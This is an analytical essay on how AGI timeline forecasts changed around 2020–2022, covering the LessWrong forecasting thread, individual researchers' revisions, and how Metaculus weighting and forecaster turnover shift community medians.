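Dettmers assumed that intelligence depends on the amount of computation, and he thought computer chips were about to stop improving. Engineers can't make a component smaller than an atom. A chip can shed only so much heat per unit of area, manufacturing faults multiply as parts shrink, and signals can't travel faster than light. He expected the industry to reach all these limits within a couple of years, with perhaps a hundredfold gain in capability still to come, which would leave computers far short of the human brain. He also didn't think companies could make up the difference by buying more chips. The chips in a cluster have to exchange data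 constantly, and in a large enough cluster this takes more time than the extra chips save. He reported that doubling the number of processors sometimes doubled the training time.

That left quantum computers, which need error correction. Nobody yet knew how fast the overhead of error correction would grow with the size of the machine. If it grew exponentially, Dettmers thought quantum computers would be useless for AI. If it grew more slowly, he expected them to overtake classical computers in about 2035 and be unimaginably faster by 2037. His curve therefore had a peak between 2035 and 2037 and nothing afterwards, because he thought AGI would never come if quantum computing failed. He first left the remaining probability off the chart, then moved it to "after 2100" at a friend's suggestion.

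Other participants pressed Dettmers on the brain, which produces human intelligence on about 20 watts. He answered that the brain packs computation far more densely than silicon ever could without overheating, and that biologists would never be able to measure it in enough detail to build a copy. A user named Veedrac replied with a thought experiment. A signal takes about five milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, and light travels about 1,500 kilometres in that time, so a machine almost as large as the moon could pass signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does. This shows that the speed of light doesn't prevent a machine from matching the brain, but it doesn't address the limits Dettmers saw in heat and cost.

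The disagreement between Dettmers and Perez was smaller than it looks from their curves. Dettmers wrote that he would be "pretty much in line with Ethan's predictions" if an AGI could make the odd "silly" mistake and only had to solve problems better than humans on average. That change in the definition would have moved him from "2037 or never" to something like Perez's curve. Perez had also taken an important number, his ceiling of 1,000 times GPT-3, mostly from conversations with Dettmers, but the mixture treats their forecasts as two separate opinions.

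### A bet on 2030

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, gave a median date of late 2034 and a 39% chance of AGI before 2030. His reasoning was close to Perez's, but he expected faster progress. He thought that if transformative AI needed at most 100,000 times the computation of existing systems, it would probably arrive within about five years. Martin gave only a 5% chance of AGI before 2030. He listed several abilities that AI still lacked, including long-term planning and cumulative learning from experience, and expected them to arrive one at a time over decades.

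A commenter proposed a bet between Kokotajlo and Martin. The commenter chose 2030, the earliest date on which the two clearly disagreed, and set the price by averaging their probabilities of AGI before then, (39% + 5%)/2 = 22%. Martin would pay Kokotajlo $78 if AGI arrived before 2030, and Kokotajlo would pay Martin $22 if it did not.

At these odds, each of them expects to gain $17 by his own estimate. Kokotajlo's expected gain is 0.39 × $78 − 0.61 × $22, and Martin's is 0.95 × $22 − 0.05 × $78.

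Martin accepted. Kokotajlo said that if he won, he would either be dead or have much less use for money. To him, the offer was a 61% chance of paying $22 and a 39% chance of getting nothing, an expected loss of about $13. He had already taken a similar bet with somebody else, $1,000 against $100, but only because a third person had lent him the possible winnings in advance. He would repay the loan with interest in 2030 if he lost, and the other bettor would repay it if he won. He said even that bet was mostly a loan at a poor interest rate. Bets are a common way to test whether people believe their forecasts, but they work badly for anyone who expects AGI to make money worthless.

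Kokotajlo and Martin also disagreed about what counts as AGI, which accounted for some of the gap between 39% and 5%. Kokotajlo argued that if the trends in computing and in the GPT series continued, a successor to GPT-3 would reach human level on almost all text-based tasks in about three years. Martin replied that such a system would be transformative AI but not AGI, because it still couldn't plan or manage its own thinking. If such a system had appeared in 2028, they could have disagreed about who had won the bet.

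### Who changed their forecasts during the thread

*Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* reports that two people, Ben Pace and Ethan Perez, revised their forecasts in the comments, and that several others did so elsewhere. The two public revisions went in opposite directions.

Pace had started with a 30% chance that humanity would reach a stable state in which nobody could build AGI on their own, and would then wait until it was safe. Adele Lopez called this "wildly optimistic". Pace agreed and cut it to 15%, which now also included the chance that civilisation would collapse. He raised his chance that existing work would lead directly to AGI within 15 years from 10% to 20%. He had also mistakenly assigned probability to the bins between 2080 and 2100 that he had meant to put after 2100.

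Perez originally put 5% of his probability after 2100. He raised this to 15% after comments from Adam Gleave, another researcher. He assigned five points to never finding the right insights, five to having the insights but too little computing power, and five to the usual tendency of projects to take longer than planned.

Neither of them cited a new result in AI. Pace changed his mind because somebody could see the number he had attached to a specific assumption and tell him it looked wrong. According to *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, this was one of the main reasons people revised their forecasts, along with seeing whether their curves were much narrower or broader than everyone else's. The curves also revealed beliefs that people hadn't stated. After seeing Kokotajlo's curve, one reader asked whether he really thought AGI was so unlikely to come after 2040 if it hadn't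 arrived by then. Kokotajlo worked out from the graph that he was giving it about a 30% chance, and stood by that.

Perez said afterwards that he would have revised more if Elicit had made it easy to average other people's curves with his own. The developer who had recomputed his distribution tried this too. The new curve kept Perez's 25% for existing methods and his 15% for after 2100, but spread the 60% in between according to datscilly's forecast instead of evenly. Its median was 2040. Perez thought it represented his views better than the original but looked rather optimistic. He suspected that it counted some possibilities twice, because datscilly's forecast already allowed for AGI from existing methods.

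Few participants said how much GPT-3 had changed their forecasts. Lopez thought many people had "updated too much" on it. Another participant said GPT-3 had significantly influenced their forecast, though more by prompting them to think harder about timelines than as evidence. If that was common, some of the early AGI dates forecast in 2020 came from people working out a forecast carefully for the first time, and GPT-3 influenced the timing of that work more than its conclusions.

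### The November questions

LessWrong readers could forecast again in November 2020, in a post with embedded Elicit questions. They answered by clicking on a probability scale and could change their answers later, and everyone could see who had chosen what. Answering took a few seconds, whereas the August thread had required a full distribution, and many more people took part than in August.

The post defined AGI as a unified system that at least matches any human's ability at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Most of its timeline questions concerned the route to AGI and none asked for a date. *elicit questions*, a saved table of Elicit's results, gives these figures:

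| Question | Combined probability | Forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI from deep learning with small variations | 33.5% | 110 | 77 |
| AGI from one to three more insights on the level of deep learning | 43.1% | 112 | 71 |
| More than three such breakthroughs needed | 25.4% | 84 | 67 |
| Scaling stops improving AI before AGI, for either reason below | 42.8% | 85 | 57 |
| … because developers can't scale any further | 24.5% | 75 | 52 |
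| … because further scaling no longer helps much | 31.6% | 66 | 52 |
| Another "AI winter" before AGI | 28.6% | 95 | 72 |

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in the field. The table is undated, but it includes a question about a new English strain of Covid-19, so it was saved in late December 2020 at the earliest. According to a note in *Updated polymarket & elicit fetchers*, the program that collected the results left out questions with fewer than ten predictions, but this doesn't affect any of the questions discussed here. Each question has more forecasts than forecasters, evidently because some people clicked more than once. They may have changed their minds or clicked by mistake.

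The first three answers exclude one another, and the post included a warning not to give them more than 100% in total. The combined figures add up to 102%, but they could exceed 100% without anyone being inconsistent, since each question had a somewhat different set of respondents. The combined answers on scaling are less consistent. As described in the post, the two reasons for scaling to fail can't both apply, so their probabilities should add up to the 42.8% for either, but they add up to 56.1%.

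Readers also disagreed about what counted as "an insight on a similar level to deep learning". One commenter listed examples, counting a successor to back-propagation (the standard method of training neural networks) as large enough and a solution to adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a network) as too small. Another thought deep learning was such a big deal that they were surprised so many people expected to need more insights of that size. So two people with the same expectations about research could easily have chosen different answers.

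Commenters found more inconsistencies in the questions about safety. One pointed out that four of the answers depended on each other, because the overall chance of AI catastrophe follows from how likely slow and sudden economic acceleration are and how likely catastrophe is after each. This commenter's intuitive answer to one of the four was 41%, but their answers to the other three implied 47.6%. The calculation assumes that one of the two kinds of acceleration must happen, and another reader thought AI might well kill everyone before the economy had time to accelerate. The economic questions also contained an error. They were about when the *growth* of world output would double, instead of output itself, so a rise in growth from 0.5% to 1% would have counted. The corrected questions then appeared next to the old ones.

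Kokotajlo gave a 93% chance of catastrophe if the people working on AI alignment stopped, and 53% if they carried on. A commenter calculated that these numbers gave that small community a 43% chance of solving the problem if there was one (1 − 53/93), and gave everything else that might prevent a catastrophe only a 7% chance of doing so. Kokotajlo replied that he had made both judgments quickly and might have made a mistake, but on reflection he still thought the 7% was right. People probably gave many of the other answers just as quickly.

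The figures from the two threads are not directly comparable. In August, four people put a number on AGI from existing methods, ranging from 5% to 30%. Each used their own definition, and some set a time limit. In November, 77 people answered with a shared definition and no time limit, and the combined figure for deep learning with small variations was 33.5%. Because of these differences, the higher figure doesn't show that confidence grew over the three months. Both groups were LessWrong readers who volunteered to answer. Nobody had run either exercise before GPT-3, so there is no earlier round for comparison, and a median of 2047 from 14 volunteers could have been earlier or later than the same people would have given in January. The threads do record how widely opinions differed in the second half of 2020 and how people argued for them.

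## Which researchers said their timelines had changed, and by how much?

Seven people who followed AI closely each gave two forecasts that can be compared, at least one of them from 2020 or 2021. Most moved their median date earlier, by between about five and fifty years. One ended up with a later date than he started with, and one showed no change.

Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher who works on robot learning, published his old and new dates together in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020). Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, revisited her 2020 figures in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). Daniel Kokotajlo, Matthew Barnett, Rohin Shah and Mati Roy posted forecasts in the August 2020 LessWrong thread and later added new ones. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo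 now leads, reconstructs his forecasts back to 2018. It also quotes the August 2021 forecast of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

| Person | What was forecast | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan | AI that can do at least 95% of economically valuable work | 2050 (2015) | 2045 (August 2020) | 5 years earlier | Better tools, less need for labelled data, larger role for computing power |
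| Kokotajlo | AGI | late 2034 (August 2020) | 2030 (about a year later) | 4 to 5 years earlier | None for the median |
| Barnett | Radical economic, technological or scientific progress | 2079 (2020) | about 2060 (undated, before December 2022) | 19 years earlier | Potential for massive investment |
| Shah | Transformative AI | about 2040 (2019) | about 2045 (undated, after the 2020 thread) | 5 years later | Cotra's report, partly offset by later arguments |
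| Roy | AI better at any task than any human alive in 2020 | after 2100 (2020) | about 2051 (undated) | about 50 years earlier, or more | Rethinking the question |
| Cotra | Transformative AI | about 2050 (2020) | about 2040 (2022) | 10 years earlier | A lower bar for "transformative" |
| Karnofsky | Transformative AI | at least 10% by 2036 (2016) | more than 10% by 2036 (August 2021) | None visible | None |

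All the forecast dates are medians except Karnofsky's. Three of the later forecasts are undated, so some of those changes may have happened in 2022, after the Metaculus median had fallen and recovered.

### Irpan's five years

In 2015, Irpan put a 10% chance on AGI by 2045, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. On 18 August 2020, he moved the 10% date to 2035 and the 50% date to 2045, and kept the 90% date at 2070.

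Irpan's median moved only five years, from 2050 to 2045, but the chance he gave AGI of arriving by 2045 rose from 10% in 2015 to 50% in 2020, a ninefold increase in the odds. The median moved so little because his 2015 distribution, unlike the wide Metaculus one, was concentrated just before 2050.

Part of the change corrected the shape of Irpan's old forecast, which he called "absurdly skewed" because it put 40% of the probability into five years and spread the next 40% over twenty. He also thought machine learning had surprised him more often than it should have, in both directions, so he widened the gap between his 10% and 90% dates from 25 years to 35. The extra uncertainty can explain his earlier 10% date but not his earlier median, for which he had three other reasons.

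The first was tools. Irpan realised that he had been judging future research by how hard it was to get things to work with existing software and methods. Those improve too, and the improvements multiply. If ten parts of the research process each get 1.26 times better, the whole process gets about ten times better. He thought this justified "shaving off a few years".

He had also expected a shortage of labelled data, meaning examples that a person has marked with the right answer, to slow progress. He estimated from the scaling studies then available that a model ten times larger would need 4 to 50 times as much data. If people had to label all of it, the work would eventually become impractical. But methods that learn from unlabelled data had improved much faster than he expected, first with images and then with GPT-3, which learned from web text that nobody had checked sentence by sentence.

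Finally, he had guessed in 2015 that half of the progress towards AGI would come from computing power and half from better algorithms. By 2020 he thought the split was more like 65 to 35. A larger role for computing power implies earlier dates because new ideas depend on the size of the research community, while consumers all over the world pay for faster hardware.

None of this yields a number, and Irpan didn't pretend that it did. He said a gut feeling had picked the particular years.

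### Kokotajlo before and after the thread

Kokotajlo's median went from late 2034 in August 2020 to 2030 about a year later. In the same comment, he said he now gave less probability to the years up to 2025, partly because 2020 had passed without AGI. He had also learned more about how hard it is to scale up computing, which takes a great deal of software engineering as well as money, and would require new chip factories for an increase of ten-thousandfold or more. He thought his most likely year might have moved slightly later even as his median moved earlier, which can happen when a distribution gets narrower. Anyone who had asked him only for his most likely year might therefore have recorded a shift to a later date.

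The bigger change seems to have come before the thread. The AI Futures Project puts his median at 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, which would mean he then moved about 15 years in at most eight months, a period that included the release of GPT-3. Nobody else in the table has a dated change of that size in that period.

Those two early medians are converted from probabilities Kokotajlo gave on the Metaculus parity question. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of parity before 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40%. Converting these to medians requires a guess about how quickly the probability rises to 50% after 2040. The 2018 median of 2070 assumes a rise of 20 points in 30 years, while the early 2020 median of 2050 assumes a faster rate of one point a year. At the slower rate, his early 2020 median would have been 2055.

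The probabilities are safer to compare. In early 2020 he gave a 40% chance by 2040, and in August 50% by the end of 2034, so his chance for 2040 had risen by more than ten points. The change is real if he read the parity question as a question about AGI, as the AI Futures Project says he did in 2018. Its account includes no reason for the change.

### Barnett and Roy, who started late

Barnett's first forecast had a median arrival date of 2079, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2049 and a 39% chance of no arrival before 2100. He thought that turning expensive, impressive demonstrations into economic performance would take a lot of work, and that a few essential tasks that were hard to automate would delay everything else.

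When he revised the median to about 2060, he cut the chance of arrival after 2100 to 25%. He no longer thought it implausible that spending on AI development might soon exceed 1% of GDP. He kept most of his reasons for a late date, including regulation, the difficulty of making AI reliable and the difficulty of automating management and physical labour. If the probability in his first forecast is spread evenly between its quartiles, that forecast gave about a 34% chance of arrival by 2060. Moving the median 19 years earlier therefore raised that chance by about 16 percentage points, most of which came from the far tail. He thought the single most likely year was probably still in the 2040s.

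By then he had also settled on a new definition of AGI, which he considered about as demanding as transformative AI or slightly easier. That change may account for a little of the 19 years.

Roy's forecast changed more. He first gave a 21% chance of AGI before 2100. He later gave 18% before 2033 and another 18% in each of the next two decades, which puts the median at about 2051.

Roy attributed much of the change to what he had been imagining, rather than to progress in AI. When he tried to picture an AI better than people at every task, he noticed that he was really picturing how hard it is to specify what people want. An AI that tidies his home is difficult to build partly because someone has to spell out "don't cause any harm in the process". When he instead considered an AI that could beat people at any *game*, where the rules already define success, his forecast was much earlier. He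 concluded that he had been forecasting AI that is both capable and aligned. Separately, in March 2022, he wrote that someone had talked to him for many hours about the scaling hypothesis (the idea that larger models and more computing will be enough for AGI) and that he could now see a path to AGI by 2040. His later forecast is undated, so it's impossible to tell how much of the fifty-year change each explanation accounts for.

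### Shah, who moved both ways

In an update beneath his forecast in the thread, Shah wrote that he had moved towards shorter timelines and that his median was now roughly 2045. He added that he had "apparently" had a median of around 2040 in 2019, which would make his new median about five years later than his 2019 one.

Between 2019 and the update, Shah read Cotra's report on biological anchors. The model in the report uses comparisons with the human brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and then estimates when somebody could afford it. Shah's median was later after he read the report, and by the time of the update it had moved only part of the way back. His shift to a later median came while the Metaculus median for weak AGI was falling or had recently fallen.

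Shah moved part of the way back mostly because of factors the model left out. AI that isn't yet transformative could speed up AI research. Training a model also takes vastly more computation than running it once, so developers may find ways to get useful work out of many runs of a less capable model, which would be cheaper to train. Shah also became more confident that models could learn what they need from short tasks, which keeps training costs down. He shifted somewhat later because he decided he had paid too little attention to regulation and to the difficulty of making AI robust. Overall, his forecast moved earlier, and none of his reasons was a new AI system.

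### Cotra and Karnofsky

Cotra did most of the work on her report between May 2019 and July 2020. It gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Her own views were close to that, though she wrote that they "bounced around quite a lot" and that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days or in response to a differently framed question. If other people's forecasts are equally unsteady, the five-year changes in the table could be day-to-day variation.

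Cotra's larger change came later. By 2022 she gave a 35% probability by 2036 and a median of about 2040. Her odds for 2036 had tripled, from 0.18 to 0.54. Under Tamay's Metaculus question, a tripling within two months would count as a surprise, but hers took two years. Cotra described her post as a catalogue of fairly gradual changes and said no sharp change in her views had prompted it.

She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was a new idea of what would count as transformative. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most machine learning research. If human developers would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times faster would shorten that to one year. The first system to transform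 the world could therefore be narrower than she had assumed, and so easier to build.

Cotra also shortened her timeline because she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. In her model that amount doubles every two and a half years, so the error equaled about eight years of hardware progress, although hardware is only one of the factors that set the date. She also saw that deep learning had kept improving with scale when it might have stalled, and that models had beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks. Weak commercial use of language models pushed her estimate slightly later.

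Karnofsky's estimate for 2036 hardly changed between 2016 and 2021, although GPT-3 came out in between. In 2016 he gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036. In August 2021 he gave more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

Someone who gives the same probability of AGI by a fixed date several years later has slightly shortened their timeline. At a constant yearly rate, a 10% chance over 20 years falls to about 7.6% after five years without AGI, so someone who still says 10% now expects slightly faster progress. Karnofsky's view may also have changed more than his public statements show, because both times he gave only a lower bound. "More than 10%" would cover a private change from 11% to 20%.

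### How much was GPT-3?

None of the seven researchers gave GPT-3 as the main reason for changing their timelines in 2020 or 2021, which is surprising because people often date the shift to its release.

Irpan discussed GPT-3 at the greatest length. He had changed his estimates before people started "toying with" it, but it motivated him to explain the change in public. His change therefore came before the July demonstrations. He might still have read the GPT-3 paper in late May, so the model could have influenced him. The results were better than he had expected, particularly the demonstrations in which it wrote code, but he didn't think GPT-3 alone was a reason "to radically adjust" what he believed possible. He thought learning from unlabelled data might be much harder outside language, and transfer learning (reusing what a system learned on one task to learn another) had progressed more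 slowly than he had hoped.

The effect of GPT-3 is hard to separate from that of computing power, though. Part of Irpan's case for computing power was that language models had kept getting better as they grew about a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and he saw no good argument that another hundredfold increase wouldn't make a qualitative difference. His argument treats GPT-3 as one point on a trend, so its release would have changed the timelines of someone who already accepted the trend less than those of someone who had doubted it.

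Barnett's case suggests that GPT-3 also had a delayed effect on timelines. In December 2022 he published *Updating my AI timelines*, which gave a median of about 2047 for transformative AI. He had tried GPT-3 before then, but he was bad at writing prompts for it and often got incoherent replies. ChatGPT then persuaded him that long chains of reasoning were less of a barrier for language models than he had believed. He put this down to his own earlier ignorance and didn't think GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had major new capabilities, which suggests he could have learned some of this from GPT-3 more than two years earlier. His other reasons for updating included his own forecasting model, which had a median of 2037, and a lower estimate of delays from regulation, which he cut from 20 years to between 3 and 10.

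People who never wrote down an earlier forecast may have reacted more strongly. One participant in the August 2020 thread expected AGI to come from scaled-up versions of GPT-3's type of network plus a couple of new design ideas, and thought all of it could happen within the decade. They added that they would have laughed at the idea five months earlier. This is a bigger change of mind than any in the table, but it can't be included there because there is no earlier date to compare.

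### Who publishes an update

People whose timelines changed are more likely to post about them than people who considered a new model and kept the same median forecast. Those who moved to earlier dates may also be keener to post than those who moved to later ones, because an earlier date for AGI sounds like a warning, while a later one sounds like a reason to relax.

Differences in who chooses to post can distort the picture. Suppose 100 people have a forecast, and after some event 20 move to earlier dates, 10 move to later dates and 70 don't change. If ten of those who moved earlier post about it, along with two of those who moved later and one of those who didn't change, more than three-quarters of the posts will report a move to earlier dates, though only a fifth of the people made one.

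The LessWrong thread partly avoids this problem because people were asked for their forecasts whether or not they had changed. Tim Dettmers, for example, reported that his view was the same as five years before. But follow-ups were voluntary. At least 14 people posted distributions in 2020, and the four known to have returned with new figures had all moved to earlier dates than in their first forecast in the thread. The others may have moved too, or they may have had nothing to add.

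Zershaaneh Qureshi ran into the same difficulty when compiling predictions about transformative AI. Many of the well-known people on the initial list had made no recent prediction. The available predictions leaned heavily towards short timelines, and Qureshi suspected that the search had favoured people who held them, so sought out the economist Robin Hanson's views as a counterweight. Hanson was also one of the few people Barnett could name, in *Updating my AI timelines*, whose timelines had not shortened by the end of 2022. The others Barnett mentioned already expected AGI within 5 to 15 years.

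Trackers that require repeated forecasts don't fix this. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* follows researchers who have published at least two precise forecasts, which leaves out anyone who saw no reason to publish a second. It also starts in about 2023, so it doesn't cover 2020.

The people who do publish also influence each other. Barnett said he moved his timelines earlier partly because almost everyone else was doing so, after making some allowance for a bandwagon effect. Cotra said she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although she thought most economists and machine learning researchers would have said the opposite. She also noticed an incentive to move too little, since a big change would make her earlier view look unreasonable. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's colleague Eli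 Lifland had a median of about 2060 in 2021, roughly the same as Karnofsky's, because he discounted the views around him on the principle that people in AI safety are selected for short timelines. Because these seven people read each other's posts, their forecasts are considerably weaker evidence than seven independent forecasts would be.

Medians reported at regular intervals give a more balanced picture than a collection of announcements, because they also show moves to later dates. The AI Futures Project's forecast history shows Kokotajlo's median moving from 2027 to the end of 2030 between January 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's moving from 2031 to 2035 over much of the same year.

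### Forecasts from memory

Shah's word "apparently" suggests that his own 2019 median surprised him, which is a warning that researchers may not remember their earlier forecasts. If he hadn't come across that median, he would have reported only a move to an earlier date, and the table would be missing its one move to a later date.

About a year after the thread, Kokotajlo gave his median as 2030. He later wrote that his median when he published a story in August 2021 had been "something like 2029", the figure the AI Futures Project uses in its history of his forecasts. The one-year difference hardly matters, and the two figures may date from slightly different times. The history's entry for November 2020 is a bigger problem. It gives a median of 2030, based on his remark that he saw a 50% chance of the "point of no return" by 2030, which is roughly when it becomes too late to prevent a catastrophe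 from AI. That point could come before AGI. The history also has no entry for August 2020, so it goes straight from 2050 to 2030 and omits the only full distribution he published that year.

People tend to forget why they changed their timelines sooner than they forget when. Lifland's entry for the middle of 2024, written less than two years later, includes the words "I forget why I updated". Irpan had his 2020 post to work from, but his later account still differed from it. Irpan (2024) wrote that most of the reason for his faster timelines in 2020 was that the scaling hypothesis had "proved it had real weight behind it". The 2020 post began with his own overconfidence and the improvement of research tools, and listed growth in computing last. The later account isn't false, since the original post also included scaling. But by 2024 scaling had become the main topic of discussion, and his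 explanation no longer mentioned the tools.

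## Did forecasters change their minds, or did the forecasters change?

A change in the Metaculus median doesn't show that anyone revised their forecast, as two different forecasts from the same researcher would, because the median may come from different people each time. Metaculus gives an example in its documentation on withdrawing forecasts. Alex gives an event an 80% chance and Bailey gives it 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. On the second day Cedar joins with 20%, and the community prediction falls to 60%, the middle of the three figures. Bailey withdraws after the third day, and it falls to 50%, 20 percentage points below where it started, although nobody has changed their number.

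This is a composition effect, meaning that the aggregate moved because forecasters joined or dropped out, not because they revised their forecasts. Long before the problem came up in AGI forecasting, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, documented it in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists. They warned against the usual practice of studying how the aggregate moves over time, because it mixes changes in people's expectations with changes in who answers. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) gives the same reason for following named individuals.

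### How Metaculus weighted the forecasts

Metaculus keeps only each person's most recent forecast. It numbers these from oldest to newest, starting at 1, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. On a date question, such as the weak AGI question, it averages the distributions using those weights, much as the organisers of the LessWrong thread used votes. On a yes-or-no question, such as the parity question, it takes a weighted median of the probabilities. Metaculus was using the e^√n formula by about 2021, but it is less certain whether it used exactly the same one in January 2020.

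Metaculus's rule of thumb is that about √N people have to make or update a forecast to change the community prediction substantially. That is four or five people when there are 20 forecasters, and about 17 when there are 284. The formula supports this rule, since the newest 17 of 284 forecasts carry 42% of the weight, the newest 22 carry half, and the newest 70 or so carry nine-tenths. The newest forecast counts about nine times as much as it would in a plain average.

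In 2020 and 2021, a forecast that nobody updated stayed in Metaculus's calculation, but its weight shrank as others came in. With 20 forecasters, the newest forecast has 32 times the weight of the oldest, and with 284 it has more than seven million times the weight. If none of the first 20 people on the weak AGI question had updated their forecasts by the time it had 284 forecasters, those 20 forecasts together would have held about a millionth of the total weight. Someone who lost interest in the question therefore came to have almost no effect on the result, though Metaculus still counted them as a forecaster.

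Metaculus has since added a rule that automatically withdraws a forecast if its owner leaves it alone for a set period, by default 10% of the question's lifetime. The rule would not have changed the history of the weak AGI question even if Metaculus had applied it from the start. Anthony (2020) set the question to close in 2200, so 10% of its lifetime is 18 years, and a forecast from January 2020 would survive until 2038.

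The weights can also move the aggregate when nobody joins and nobody revises. Metaculus lets users "reaffirm" a forecast by entering it again, which makes it the newest. Suppose ten people give a 60% chance of AGI by some date, and ten others later give 30%. The older forecasts get 18% of the weight, so the community prediction is 35%. If the first ten then reaffirm, the weights swap and the prediction rises to 55%. Someone looking at the graph would reasonably attribute the 20-point jump to a development in AI.

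### Splitting a change in two

A little algebra separates revision from entry. Let F be the community's averaged probability that AGI arrives by a fixed date. Before some event, the people who have already forecast average S0, and afterwards the same people average S1. People who have joined in the meantime average J1. The two groups' shares of the total weight are w_old and w_new, which sum to 1. Then

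change in F = w_old(S1 − S0) + w_new(J1 − S0)

This follows because F starts at S0 and ends at w_old × S1 + w_new × J1. The w_old term is revision and the w_new term is entry.

Suppose 20 people give AGI an average chance of 30% by 2035. Then 40 more people arrive with an average of 60%, and none of the original 20 changes their forecast. If everyone counts equally, w_new is two-thirds, and the aggregate rises by 2/3 × 30 = 20 points, to 50%. If each newcomer counts double, w_new is four-fifths, and the aggregate rises by 24 points, to 54%. On Metaculus, the original 20 would keep only about 2% of the weight unless they returned, so the aggregate would rise to 59%, close to the newcomers' average.

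The formula can give entry too much credit. Suppose the 20 revise from 30% to 50% because of some news, and the 40 newcomers, who have read the same news, also average 50%. With equal weights, revision gets a third of the 20-point rise and entry gets the rest, because the formula compares the newcomers with what the others *used* to think. Yet the aggregate would have reached 50% without them. Rearranging the same terms gives a version that avoids this:

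change in F = (S1 − S0) + w_new(J1 − S1)

Now revision accounts for all 20 points and entry for none. The second version is better for judging whether forecasters changed their minds, since S1 − S0 is how far the aggregate would have moved if nobody had joined. The two versions give the same result when the original forecasters don't revise, and they can differ a lot when everybody reacts to the same event.

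Both versions apply to the probability of arrival by a fixed date, not to the median date. The median of a combined distribution isn't the average of the individual medians, so a statement such as "12 of the 18 years came from newcomers" has no single meaning. The parity question also needs different treatment, because a median of probabilities can jump where an average would move smoothly. If all 20 of the original forecasters said 30% and all 40 newcomers said 60%, the median would jump from 30% to 60%, even with equal weights.

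S0 and S1 can also differ because weights shift within the original group. If only its more confident members return and reaffirm their forecasts, their share of the group's weight grows and S1 exceeds S0, so the formula counts a revision even though nobody changed their forecast. To avoid this, an analyst would have to hold each person's weight within the group constant.

### What the forecaster counts allow

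More than nine in ten of the 284 people who had forecast on the weak AGI question by mid-March 2022 had joined after the early forecast of 2050.

The economists' survey has a much steadier membership than the weak AGI question, where the number of forecasters grew fourteenfold in about two years. Clements (2021), in *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?*, examined 96 of the survey's quarterly rounds, from 1991 to 2014. On average, a round had 39 respondents, of whom between one and two were new, and about as many left. Clements still thought this turnover was worth investigating.

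Clements also repeats Engelberg and colleagues' view that turnover is safe to ignore if the organisers recruit people at random from a stable population and people's decisions to take part are unrelated to their beliefs about the thing being forecast. Metaculus met neither condition. Its users choose their own questions, and someone who thinks AGI might be near has more reason to seek out a question about it than someone who considers the idea silly. People who strongly disagree with the published median also have a reason to join, whether they think it is too high or too low.

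Newcomers could explain all of the 2020 fall in the forecast date. If people joined at a steady rate, which they probably didn't, the question gained roughly ten forecasters a month and had roughly 90 by mid-August 2020. Over the same months, the chance of weak AGI before 2050 rose from 50% to somewhere around 70% or 75%. If the first 20 forecasters stayed at 50% and never came back, they would have had less than 1% of the total weight under Metaculus's system by August, so the newcomers would have needed to average 70% to 75%. In a plain average of all 90, the newcomers would have needed to average 76% to 82%. Either range would be unsurprising for people who had just seen GPT-3.

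The starting point is also unreliable. When the question had 20 forecasters, the newest five carried more than half of the weight, so the "2050" in early 2020 was mostly the opinion of a handful of people. A different handful might have started the series at 2040 or 2065. Part of the fall may just be the usual settling of a new question.

Some existing Metaculus users presumably also moved their dates earlier, as people who follow AI closely were doing at about this time. Irpan, for example, did so in August. Users who revised would also have regained the weight that their old forecasts had lost. The counts show that enough new forecasters joined to produce the fall by themselves, but they are far from proof that this is what happened.

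A small group could likewise have produced the rise in the median date in 2021. Between February and October, the community's probability of weak AGI before 2047 fell from about 62% to 50%. The question had at most 284 forecasters in October. If it had that many, and the last 17 forecasts came from newcomers who averaged about 33%, they could have caused the whole 12-point fall without anyone else changing their forecast. With fewer forecasters, fewer newcomers would have been enough. Seventeen existing users who had become more sceptical could have moved the aggregate by a similar amount.

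However, the rise rules out the simplest theory about turnover, that AGI enthusiasts kept arriving and pulled the date earlier. The number of forecasters can only have grown between August 2020 and October 2021, yet the median date moved 15 years later. If newcomers caused both the fall and the rise, those who came in 2021 must have been considerably more sceptical than those who came in 2020. Alternatively, many of the 2020 arrivals may have lost interest, so that a few regulars who were more sceptical and kept updating dominated the average again. That kind of turnover wouldn't show up in the count of forecasters, which never falls when somebody stops paying attention.

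### April 2022

The fall in the median just after this period is the best-documented case, because people who noticed it also noted the number of forecasters. In *6 year decrease of Metaculus AGI prediction*, Chris Leong attributed the median's drop to 2036 to a set of recent papers. He took the drop as a reason to prepare for short timelines by speeding up work on alignment.

In the comments, basil.halperin asked whether earlier forecasters had moved their dates or new people with shorter timelines had joined. He cited the month's rise from 284 to 354 forecasters as a "crude metric". AllAmericanBreakfast wrote that 60 forecasters had joined in the last few days. If both figures are right, about 60 of the month's 70 new forecasters joined in those few days.

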